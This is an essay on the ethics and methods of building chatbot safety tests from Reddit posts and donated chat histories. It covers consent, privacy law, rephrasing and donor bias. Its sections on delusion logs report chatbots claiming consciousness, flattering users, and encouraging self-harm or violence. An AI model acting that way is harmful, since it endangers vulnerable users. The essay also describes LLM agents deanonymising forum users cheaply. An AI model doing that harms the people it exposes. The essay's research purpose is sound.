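*Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021), a study of Reddit posts about opioids, states that users were fully aware that their posts were public, that pseudonyms made it unlikely that anyone could discover who they were, and that the research didn't require informed consent.

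Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether they need consent to use public posts. Reagle (2022) recounts one dispute in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*. Sharf argued that researchers should ask people for consent to use their public messages and should not treat silence as agreement. Rodham and Gavin called this unnecessarily extreme, arguing that people who post on open forums intend the public to read their messages.

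An archive may keep a copy of a public post after the writer has deleted the original. Reagle traced quotations in four research reports to deleted posts. Pushshift, one of the archives he used, had originally also included posts from private communities. He mentions early findings that people with throwaway accounts routinely delete their posts in advice communities. Evaluators can respect these deletions by checking that a post is still online before they use it. *Towards Expectation Detection in Language* (2026), a study of what patients expect from treatments, retrieved its posts again from Reddit and excluded those that users had deleted.

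People can also publish something deliberately without realising how much it reveals. Researchers who upload papers to the arXiv repository usually have to include the source files, which may contain private comments between co-authors. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are surprised to learn that anyone can download these files. It concludes that public availability should be the starting point for ethical reasoning. If computer scientists misjudge who will read their files, a frightened person posting on a forum may well misjudge who will read the post.

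Many users don't want their public posts to be free for anyone to use. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61.2% didn't know that researchers used tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not use them without permission. Respondents were much less comfortable with researchers studying a person's entire history than with researchers using isolated posts. The survey concerned Twitter and research in general, so it doesn't show what Reddit users think about chatbot tests. Survey preferences alone don't create a duty to follow them, but these results undermine the claim that people who post in public have accepted every later use.

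Helen Nissenbaum's philosophical theory of contextual integrity explains why somebody might reasonably object to the use of public forum posts as prompts. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. What fits depends on who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people share it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an infection with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

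Suppose the woman with the tracker asks her question in a forum about stalking. She expects people with similar experiences to read it and offer help. If an evaluator copies the question into a public dataset, software developers receive the same information and use it to test a product. She might object to that even though she knew strangers could read her post.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity allows a new use of information if it serves the purposes of the original setting better than existing practice does. The woman posted because she wanted safe advice, and a test that leads chatbots to give safer advice arguably serves that purpose. Using her post to advertise car alarms would be harder to justify this way. But somebody has to decide what a forum's purposes and norms are. Members may disagree about them, and evaluators have an interest in interpreting them in a way that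 permits their work.

Support groups are a harder case than a general forum about phones. Their members write for each other, and some may stop if they learn that researchers are collecting their posts. The group would then lose their contributions, even if nobody ever identified a member. Researchers can also expose people by revealing details of the setting. Reagle describes a 1990s study that disguised the names of people in a sexual-abuse forum but gave the forum's name and the date and time of the posts.

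### Two replies from researchers

Researchers often reply that they can't ask everyone for consent. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, notes that asking thousands of users is often infeasible. It adds that ethical guidelines accept research without consent if the researchers protect users' anonymity.

Asking for consent is impractical for three million posts, but less so for 450, since an evaluator could send 450 messages in a week. A better reason for not asking is that the message could endanger a woman if her partner saw it on her phone. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of posts about AI companions, similarly notes that asking for consent would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures.

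Although contacting a poster can be dangerous, evaluators could still consult a forum's moderators, announce the project there and let people opt out. Sum and colleagues told moderators that they planned to share their findings with the communities they studied, and several were interested. Moderators can't consent on behalf of every member, but they may know which posts an outsider should not use.

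Researchers also reply that better tests benefit the group. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users may not know that researchers use their posts, but argue that the research can improve support for people with similar problems. *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media* (Golder, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 studies and found that people's views of such research depended partly on its benefits and on who was doing it.

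However, the woman whose post an evaluator uses may gain nothing from it, and she bears any risk of exposure. A benefit to survivors in general can justify a very small risk to her, but not a large one. Both replies therefore hold only if using the posts adds little or no harm.

### What the rules allow

The Common Rule, the main US rules on research with people, applies when researchers interact with someone or use identifiable private information. A post on an open forum usually isn't private in this sense. The rules also exempt secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Under these rules, Sum and colleagues' Reddit data fell outside their ethics board's remit, though they followed the board's standards for interviews. A review process reached the same conclusion about *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), although that study used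 posts about subjects such as self-harm and suicide by people who may have been minors.

The Common Rule mainly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company testing its own chatbot may fall outside it anyway. Meiklejohn and colleagues say their institution has no ethics board of this kind, and that internal experts in fields such as ethics, law and privacy reviewed the plan instead.

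The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data about health, sex life, religion and several other sensitive subjects. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this requires a clear and informed choice to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. Somebody who writes about their own depression probably meets that condition in an open forum but probably not in a closed group.

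The exception covers only what people make public about themselves. If a mother posts about her daughter's anorexia, the daughter hasn't made anything public. Forum posts about abuse, illness and family conflict are full of information about other people, so this limit matters a great deal for evaluation sets.

Even when the exception applies, evaluators still need a general legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. They must also normally inform the people concerned, but can publish a notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. A separate exception for research depends on safeguards and on EU or national law. Rephrasing a post doesn't avoid these duties, because evaluators have to collect and read the original first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data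 and the rules on sensitive data in AI development, so evaluators should check the current text before they start.

Reddit's terms also restrict how posts can be used. *Understanding who uses Reddit* noted in 2021 that Reddit's privacy policy explicitly allowed third parties to copy posts through its official interface. But in 2024 Reddit introduced a Public Content Policy that requires an agreement for commercial use, and it opened a programme through which academic researchers can apply for data. Its developer terms also require people who hold copies to remove content that users have deleted. A company that uses posts to improve a product will find it harder to claim non-commercial use than a university would.

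These terms still apply to posts downloaded from an archive. *What Parents Can See* used Arctic Shift, an archive that republishes Reddit posts without a licence, and acknowledges that Reddit's terms still cover the posts. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that their use follows Reddit's policy on public content. Their source dataset came from a general web crawl that obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers.

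### Whether somebody could identify the writer

The assumption that using posts adds no harm has usually relied on pseudonyms and the effort it takes to identify the people behind them. Reagle knew of no user harmed by a research report, although he adds that it may have happened. But people do sometimes make the effort to identify a user. He describes a *New York Times* journalist who worked out who was quoted in a study and interviewed them.

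AI models have made it much cheaper to identify people from their posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with web access could do this. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, so about 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

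The researchers also tested the agents on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. They estimate that the agents identified nine of the scientists, but the true figure is uncertain because a person had to judge whether the matches were right.

Lermen and colleagues say their prepared profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so these results don't mean agents could identify two thirds of the people on a survivors' forum. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and the scientists had discussed their past research, which gave the agents something specific to look for.

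People are also easier to match when they have written more. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match the same person's comments about films in different Reddit communities. When they set the method so that 90% of its matches were right, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A few details can be enough to identify the writer of a post. Suppose each detail fits one person in 20, independently of the others. In a country of 300 million people, one detail leaves 15 million candidates, five leave about 94, and seven would usually leave only the writer. An account with hundreds of posts can easily contain seven such details, while a single rephrased question may contain none. For example, one question in HelpBench asks whether someone with access to the writer's AirPods could use them to track the writer,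 which reveals little except that the writer owns AirPods.

A rephrased question could still help someone identify the writer. Anyone who finds the original post can open the account and read everything else the writer has posted there, so a pseudonym may no longer protect them. Rephrasing therefore has to prevent readers from tracing the question back to the post.

In a population of 300 million, a detail that fits one person in 1,000 leaves a stranger with 300,000 candidates, but it may convince an abusive partner who already suspects who wrote the post. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) gives recognition by a partner as an example of the risks that people struggle to judge when they post. Tests like those by Lermen and colleagues don't measure this risk, because they start with many candidates.

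The assumption that nobody would bother to identify a poster now offers little protection for whole accounts, which somebody could check by the hundred for a few dollars each. It never offered much protection against a poster's partner, who has a strong motive to try. A short question with no distinctive details is still fairly safe from strangers, mainly because it gives them too little to work with. Cheaper identification could also bring more pseudonymous posts under the GDPR, because whether a text counts as personal data depends partly on the cost and time that identifying someone would take.

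### What rephrasing protects

Rephrasing is meant to stop people from finding the original post, but it often fails. Reagle examined 22 research reports that quoted Reddit users and looked for the sources with ordinary search tools. He found sources for all three reports that quoted posts word for word, and for 11 of the 19 in which researchers said they had reworded them.

Some of the failures were simple mistakes. One researcher had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase. Others had changed only the punctuation, or kept unusual words that were easy to search for. One had reworded the comments but quoted the titles of their discussions. Naming a single community and year also made posts much easier to find, while posts drawn from a dozen or more communities were hard to find.

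Rewording protected sources best when researchers checked whether the new phrases still led back to the original posts. Two researchers searched for their reworded phrases and changed them until they could no longer find the source, and Reagle could not find any of those sources either. Another researcher had tested only with a broad Google search, and Reagle found 12 of that report's 17 sources by searching more narrowly. He did most of this work before language models made it easy to search by meaning, so sources he could not find then could be findable today.

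HelpBench changed its posts far more thoroughly than most of these reports. On average, a rephrased question shared only 4% of its three-word sequences with the original, which makes the original hard to find by searching for exact phrases. The average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts' meaning was 0.56, where identical texts would score 1.

Neither average shows whether somebody could find a particular post. A similarity of 0.56 might be safe if thousands of other posts were just as close, but not if none were. The source dataset consists of links to posts, labelled by topic, and Thomas and colleagues list the public release of millions of posts among the benefits of their work. Anyone trying to trace a HelpBench question could therefore search only a few million labelled posts instead of all of Reddit. Evaluators could measure this risk by searching the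 source dataset for each rephrased question and counting how often the original post is the top result. They could then rewrite or remove those questions.

Meiklejohn and colleagues add that rephrasing reduces the risk of an inflated score, because the model is less likely to have seen the exact question in training.

### What rephrasing costs

A rewritten post may no longer sound like the person who wrote it. Suppose somebody posts "pls he keeps turning up idk how, shaking rn". A model might turn this into "My ex keeps showing up wherever I go and I can't work out how." The new version is still an informal request for the same help, but the model has removed the abbreviations and the panic, and added an ex the writer never mentioned.

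Meiklejohn and colleagues say that they kept the vernacular and nuance of the original questions, but this is hard to reconcile with their instruction to the model to use a different writing style. Some emotion survived, as in a published question where a person who has lost Discord channels in an attack says that they are scared. But dialect, spelling and broken sentences are part of the style that the model had to change. They can affect a model's score, as they did with the Latin-letter messages that Khullar and colleagues studied.

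A model may also miss the special meaning of ordinary words. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), tried using Microsoft's Copilot to disguise posts. One person had written about using ChatGPT to "confess". For people with OCD, confessing can be a compulsion, and the word suggested that the writer knew this. Copilot changed it to sharing "really personal confessions", which suggests a secret instead. The study went back to rewording the posts by hand.

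Older tools for rewording text have similar problems. In *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur (2022) tested two commercial programs on quotations from invented posts. They checked whether Google could find the source and whether 19 people thought the reworded text kept its meaning. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) summarises their conclusion that such programs could help, but that researchers needed openly described methods whose effects they understood.

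Removing personal details from a post can change the right answer, and the details that identify someone are often the ones that make the question worth testing. For example, a 15-year-old who is being blackmailed over a photo needs different advice from a 40-year-old. HelpBench removed or changed ages where possible, which was reasonable because ages help to identify people.

Users face the same conflict when they write. Krsek and colleagues asked 21 Reddit users to check their own posts with a program that highlighted personal details. The users altered only 15% of the highlighted details and said the ones they left were especially important to their meaning. An evaluator could keep such facts in a general form, such as "under 18", which is usually enough for the rubric and applies to millions of people.

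Evaluators could also measure how rephrasing affects scores by running the original posts and the rephrased versions through the same model, scoring both with the same rubric and publishing the difference. If the model scored 82% on the rephrased questions and 74% on the originals, readers would know that the published set was about eight points too easy. Evaluators should use a model on their own computers for this, because sending the original posts to a company would expose them to another organisation.

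### Choosing what to release

Evaluators differ in what they publish. Prakash and colleagues released the source questions from their study of technology-facilitated abuse, while HelpBench contains only rephrased ones. Quoting people word for word has been common in research on Reddit. In a review cited by Reagle, 28.5% of 727 studies quoted posts directly and only 2.5% said they had paraphrased them. Recent studies seem more cautious. For example, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) paraphrases all its Reddit examples and omits usernames and community names.

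The main options protect people in different ways:

| What evaluators release | What it preserves | Who could find the writer's post | If the writer deletes the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Wording and facts | Almost anyone with a search engine | Copies remain |
| Links or post numbers only | Wording and facts, while the post is online | Anyone who follows the link | The text disappears, except from archives |
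| Rephrased text | The problem and most facts | Someone with good search tools | The rephrased version remains |
| Composite of several posts | The kind of problem | Very few people | The composite remains |
| Original text, for approved researchers | Wording and facts | Approved researchers, or anyone after a leak | The holder can remove it |

Releasing only links respects deletions, but the evaluation set shrinks as people delete posts, so two developers who test their models a year apart may use different questions. Links also lead readers straight to the writers, and labels can add to that risk. *What Parents Can See* planned to release post numbers but not its labels, because a list that linked posts to emotional disclosures would make it easier to profile teenagers. It also paraphrased its quotations to hide their sources, though the list of post numbers would make those sources easier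 to find.

A composite prompt combines details from several people's posts. An evaluator might take a tracker in a car from one post, a shared phone plan from another and an ex with house keys from a third. Reagle notes that some researchers see this kind of invention as the most ethical way to protect people, while others suspect fraud. One researcher told him that an audience of sociologists was upset to learn that the quotations in a talk were not authentic. This objection is weaker for evaluation sets, because a prompt doesn't have to be evidence of what a particular person said. Evaluators should still say that the prompts are composites.

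The details combined in a composite may also not make sense together, or may describe a situation that nobody faces. Even a small change, such as turning a partner into an ex, changes the right answer if the partner still lives in the house. An expert therefore has to check each composite and write its rubric from the final version. Composites also tend to lose the odd details that make real questions difficult, because an evaluator would remove those first.

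Restricted access keeps the original wording and limits who can see it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a plan to share its collection of Reddit posts about poverty only with verified researchers. They must agree not to identify or contact anyone, pass the data on or link it to other sources. The data holders will also honour reasonable requests to remove posts. But such an agreement can't prevent a leak, and restricting access means fewer people can check the results.

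For most sensitive topics, it seems best to publish rephrased or composite questions and keep the originals under restricted access long enough to measure how much rewriting weakens the evaluation. Evaluators should then delete the originals, because a private collection of survivors' posts is itself a risk. If the posts come from a small support group, members may recognise each other's stories even in a composite. An evaluator who can't get the moderators' agreement should leave that group's posts out.

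## Using conversations people have had with chatbots

An evaluator who turns a forum post into a prompt has to guess how its writer would have put the problem to a chatbot. A record of a real conversation contains the person's actual wording, what they added later and what the chatbot answered. Researchers outside AI companies get such records mainly through data donation, in which people voluntarily share their own records. Donation can reach people who would never post in public, but they have to be willing to show researchers what they typed in private.

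### How a donation works

Procedures differ, but a careful donation has five steps:

1. The donor reads what the researchers want and why, and consents.
2. The donor exports their chat history, usually as a file from the chatbot company.
3. A program on the donor's own device removes names, email addresses and similar details.
4. The donor looks through what is left and deletes anything they don't want to share.
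5. The donor uploads the file, and the researchers store it securely for a fixed period.

Researchers can let people attach conditions to their consent. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of willingness to donate, some participants could choose how much data to share, for what purpose, where the researchers would store it and for how long.

When people donate their chatbot conversations anonymously, it can be impossible to delete them later. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) could withdraw at any time, but the researchers couldn't delete a donated ChatGPT history on request because they kept no link between a person and a file. Not keeping that link does protect donors if somebody steals the files.

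It also matters where the program removes the names. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a script that removed them on donors' devices before the upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) uses histories from the same collection but says the names were removed automatically, immediately after the files arrived. The researchers may have done both. But if names left the donors' devices even briefly, the donors had to trust the researchers' server as well as the script.

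Few donors can check everything they hand over. The 300 ChatGPT users who donated their histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) averaged 461 conversations each. An export may also contain material the donor has never seen. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved notes about its users for later conversations, more than 95% of them without the user asking. Some of these notes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

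Donated histories have the advantage that people wrote them before they knew researchers would read them. Users of the chatbot service behind WildChat, a public collection of millions of conversations, knew in advance that it would share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 similarly active WildChat users and found that donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, while the WildChat users averaged 2.6. Other differences between the services could explain some of this gap. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who turns to a chatbot only in a crisis.

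Exporting her chat history is risky for the woman whose partner reads her phone, because it puts all her saved conversations into one file that he might find among her downloads. If she protects herself by deleting each conversation, the file won't contain her question about the tracker. Researchers can't ask her to keep her history until she can donate it, because that would put her in danger.

### Three collections

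Whom researchers ask greatly affects the conversations they collect, as three collections show. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, gathered young people's conversations for the YAIR test set. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who had delusions while using chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied health conversations in four countries.

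| | Yu and colleagues | Moore and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15, aged 13–21, in the US | 19 who reported psychological harm | 1,252 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
| Recruitment | High schools and online | Survey, referrals and a support organisation | A site for paid online tasks |
| Conversations | 344 | 4,761 | 202,590, of which 15,555 about health |
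| Who chose the material | The participants, in excerpts | Users or relatives | Nobody, as donors gave complete histories |
| Likely to miss | Teenagers who can't ask a parent | People who don't see the harm | People who rarely go online, older people |

### Teenagers' conversations

Yu and colleagues collected chatbot conversations from eleven teenagers aged 13 to 17 and four young adults. They explained the study to the teenagers' parents in a video call and obtained their consent, then asked the teenagers for theirs. Each participant had a video session with a researcher, exported conversations from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI (a site where users talk to invented characters), and chose which parts to share.

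The researchers split the conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled them using a list of 84 risks from earlier work. They found seven risks missing from the list, including chatbots introducing sexual undertones unprompted and users relying on a chatbot to interpret their relationships. Conversations from 15 people were enough to expose these gaps, which is a good reason to collect real conversations, even from a few people.

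With the additions, the list had 91 risks, and 66 of them appeared in the conversations. Some of the other 25 may be rare, and the participants may have held others back. A few, such as the use of children's data to train a model, can't appear in a conversation at all. The sample is too small to tell rare risks from ones the participants held back. Even if one teenager in ten had encountered a particular risk, a random sample of 15 would include none of those teenagers about a fifth of the time.

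To fill the gaps, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent scenarios and DeepSeek R1 write dialogues for them. This added 8,450 exchanges, so 68% of YAIR is synthetic. The models refused to write some of the most serious cases, such as simulated child abuse, and the synthetic part covers only 78 of the 91 risks. The additions raised the share of unsafe exchanges from 23% to 61%. Researchers can therefore use YAIR to test whether a safety filter recognises a risk, but not to estimate how often teenagers encounter it.

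Existing filters did badly on the test portion of YAIR. OpenAI's moderation tool caught less than 5% of the unsafe exchanges, while a filter that Yu and colleagues trained on the rest of YAIR caught 89%. But almost three quarters of the test exchanges were synthetic, and the new filter was trained on dialogues produced the same way. Its advantage might therefore be smaller on real conversations, depending on how realistic the synthetic ones are.

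Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may differ from other young people. Requiring parental consent probably increases any difference, because it discourages teenagers who have something to hide from their parents. US rules allow an ethics board to waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, for example in research on neglected or abused children, if the researchers provide another safeguard. Evaluators who need these teenagers' conversations should consider applying for a waiver, although taking part would still be risky for a teenager whose parent checks their phone.

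### Conversations during delusions

Moore and colleagues ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 in which people could describe psychological harm from a chatbot and upload their logs. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The organisation had names and other identifiers removed before the researchers saw these logs. Journalists referred some of the other participants after investigating their stories.

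A support organisation can judge whether somebody is well enough to take part, and people who trust it may share logs they would never upload to a university website. But it reaches only people who have come to see their experience as harmful. Somebody who still believes a chatbot has revealed a secret of physics has no reason to join. The researchers also left out logs that were not in English, were in formats that were hard to process, or showed no signs of delusion.

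The 19 logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely. Google's Gemini labelled them with 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot presented itself as conscious. On a sample of 560 labels, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages that Gemini had missed, such as any that used a euphemism for suicide.

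The chatbots presented themselves as conscious in 21% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%. Either would be alarming, but both come from a few dozen messages by a handful of people, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

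Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of users without delusions. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or similar affirmation, but that may be common in ordinary conversations too. The study can describe what happened to these 19 people, one of whom died by suicide, but not how often this happens or whether the chatbots caused it.

The logs still show how conversations develop over many messages, which a set of single prompts can't. For example, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. An evaluator could give a new model one of these conversations up to a dangerous point and score what it writes next. This would test whether the model can change course, but not whether it would have reached that point by itself. Other evaluators would have to collect their own logs, because Moore and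 colleagues have published their codes and labelling program but won't release the conversations in full.

Filtering can also remove the beginning of a problem. For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from two companion services, Replika and Character.AI. They kept 145 after dropping short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This makes sense in a study of personal disclosure. But an evaluator who discarded role-play would have lost the start of one case described by Moore and colleagues, in which a participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a conscious version of one of the characters.

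### Health conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age and gender. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the safety of answers about health on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less:

| | Health conversations | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% |
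| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% |

This method counts a conversation as high-risk if even one answer gets a low score, so longer conversations look worse. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of a low score, 9% of conversations with three answers would be high-risk, but 26% of those with ten would be. This could partly explain why the high-risk share rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest longer conversations and a greater willingness to answer as possible causes. Publishing the share of individual answers that scored 3 or less would help to separate the two.

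For context-aware scoring, the researchers built a profile of each user from earlier conversations. Using the profiles raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. This increase can't simply be added to the figures in the table, because it comes from 5,657 conversations whose users had already revealed something about their health or circumstances. These conversations were riskier to begin with, with a high-risk share of 26% to 38% without the profile and 43% to 52% with it. They came from only 427 users, and about half of the conversations came from 107 Brazilians.

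Once the judge knew about the user's health, the high-risk share changed most for conversations about fitness, rising by 26 to 30 points in each of the four countries. An evaluator who tested only questions about symptoms would miss this. In the high-risk cases the researchers read, users had usually mentioned the relevant fact, such as an ulcer or an operation, in the same conversation or an earlier one. The model is clearly at fault if the fact was in the same conversation, but it could use a fact mentioned months before only if the service had kept it.

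No clinician checked the ratings. One researcher read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but someone looking for the reason behind a bad rating will usually find one. The check also didn't cover dangerous answers that the judge had rated as safe. The profile lowered the scores of 34% to 41% of conversations, raised those of 12% to 14%, and left roughly half unchanged, so it didn't lead the judge to mark every answer down.

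The donors were a convenience sample: people who did paid tasks online and were easy to recruit. Most were young, and most of those in India and Pakistan were men. Only 21 of the Pakistani donors were over 35. The results show that real users in these countries get answers that look dangerous, but they don't show how common such answers are among groups such as older women in rural Pakistan.

Choosing conversations by topic can also miss health problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified 7.7% of the donated conversations as about health. Zaman and Hoque, who used a broader definition that included diet and sleep, found personal health information in 21% of the conversations they examined from the same collection. A person may mention depression while asking for help with a job application, and an evaluator who searched only health conversations would miss it.

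### Who donates

None of these three collections shows how donors differ from people who were asked and declined. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could examine this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* because they surveyed both groups. They paid 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States $4 each for the survey and offered another $20 for chat histories, which 237 people (21%) accepted. Donors had to install a browser extension and could delete sensitive passages before uploading.

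Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, other things being equal. People who had used the service for longer or were more willing to tell chatbots personal things were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. The paper's text describes heavy users as more likely to donate, but its statistical table shows the opposite.

So donated conversations don't always over-represent people who are doing well. Among these users, those who were unhappier and more open with chatbots donated more often. This might help an evaluator find failures, but it would distort an estimate of how often they occur. The pattern may also be different elsewhere. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a study of four social media services in which the traits that predicted donation varied by service. The paper also warns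 that people who are willing to donate may not manage to complete the donation.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman, to adjust for who donated. It starts from the idea that a person whose recorded traits made donation unlikely must have had some unrecorded reason to donate. If that reason is also connected with the outcome, such as well-being, the donors' results will be off in a predictable way:

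donors' average outcome = outcome expected from their recorded traits + *c* × λ

Here λ grows as the chance of donating falls. It is about 0.8 for people with a 50% chance and 1.4 for people with a 20% chance. The factor *c* measures how strongly the unrecorded reasons for donating are connected with the outcome. If *c* were −0.5 on a seven-point scale of well-being, donors who had a 50% chance of donating would score 0.4 points lower than similar people in general, and donors who had a 20% chance would score 0.7 points lower. The method estimates *c* from the data and removes this difference.

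The correction needs information about people who declined, which Zhang and colleagues had from their survey. It also assumes that the unrecorded influences on donation and on the outcome follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and nobody can check this for people who didn't donate. The correction works best when some factor affects the decision to donate but has no other connection with the outcome. Without such a factor, it is hard to separate the effect of λ from the effect of the traits used to calculate it.

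Zhang and colleagues' correction is weak on this last point. They predicted donation from gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the service, and all four also appear in their model of well-being. The correction therefore depends heavily on the assumed bell shape. It also leaves out willingness to disclose and intensity of use, although both predicted donation.

A future study could do better by offering randomly chosen people $10 or $30 for their logs. The larger sum should persuade more people to donate, and it can't affect conversations that have already taken place. But it would put more pressure on people who need the money. No version of the correction would account for people who never saw the survey or conversations that donors left out.

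### What the logs reveal without names

Chat histories can still reveal personal details after names are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this with histories from 1,057 of the donors in the four countries. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked the open model Llama 3.3 to guess each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

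The model identified the country of 95% of the Indians, 81% of the Brazilians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. The first 5% of a history was often enough. Some users were easy to place, since a person who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian. It is unclear whether the researchers had removed place names from the messages before this test. If they hadn't, the results are weaker evidence of how much identifying information remains after careful editing.

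The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was male. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. With these error rates, an evaluator who reweighted the results using the model's guesses, instead of asking donors about their traits, would put the share of women at about 22%, when it was really 34%.

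Knowing a donor's country, gender and age group makes them easier to identify, and a long chat history adds many more details. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, most often about work, education and habits. They recommend controlled access for researchers and agreements that forbid re-identification. For an evaluation set, it would also help to take one conversation from each donor and never publish which conversations belong together.

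### Other people in the conversation

A donor can consent only for themselves, but people tell chatbots about their children, partners, patients and colleagues. About 17,000 of the messages that Zaman and Garimella classified were mainly about family life and relationships. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. So a mother who donates her chat history may also hand over her child's medical history.

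Leaving out every conversation about somebody else would protect the people discussed, but it would also hide harm to them. In one of the donated conversations, the chatbot advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. The baby couldn't have asked the question, so this failure could only appear in a conversation somebody else had about the baby.

Asking everyone mentioned in a conversation for permission isn't workable either. If the woman with the tracker needed her partner's consent, he would learn what she had written and could stop her from sharing it. A child with anorexia has a much stronger claim to privacy than an abusive partner does. Evaluators could ask donors to mark conversations that are mainly about another person. The evaluators could then remove details the rubric doesn't need and publish a rewritten version. When the other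 person is an older child, donors could often ask the child for permission.

### Conversations that companies hold

AI companies already have the conversations of people who would never donate their chat logs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people a week. Moore and colleagues, by comparison, found 69 suicidal messages in all their logs. But such estimates depend on automatic labelling, and Moore and colleagues advise caution about any proportion produced this way. A company also knows little about its users' lives beyond what they type.

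Companies use real conversations in their safety tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes tests built from conversations meant to represent real use. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it had its model Claude continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. This test is demanding because the model may have to recover from an earlier answer that went wrong. But it includes only conversations that users chose to share, so it may miss people in despair who closed the window instead.

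Neither company published these conversations, which is right for the users but means outsiders can't check the tests. A reader can't tell how many prompts came from teenagers, people writing in Hindi or people whose devices someone else monitors. They also can't see whether the scoring would catch a missing warning. Companies could publish counts by language, age group and type of situation without exposing anybody, and let independent clinicians inspect a random sample of prompts and scores on the companies' premises.

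Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. These records would include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that long conversations are hard to anonymise fully, so restrictions on access would have to provide most of the protection.

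Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator request some non-public company data to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to minors and to mental health. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

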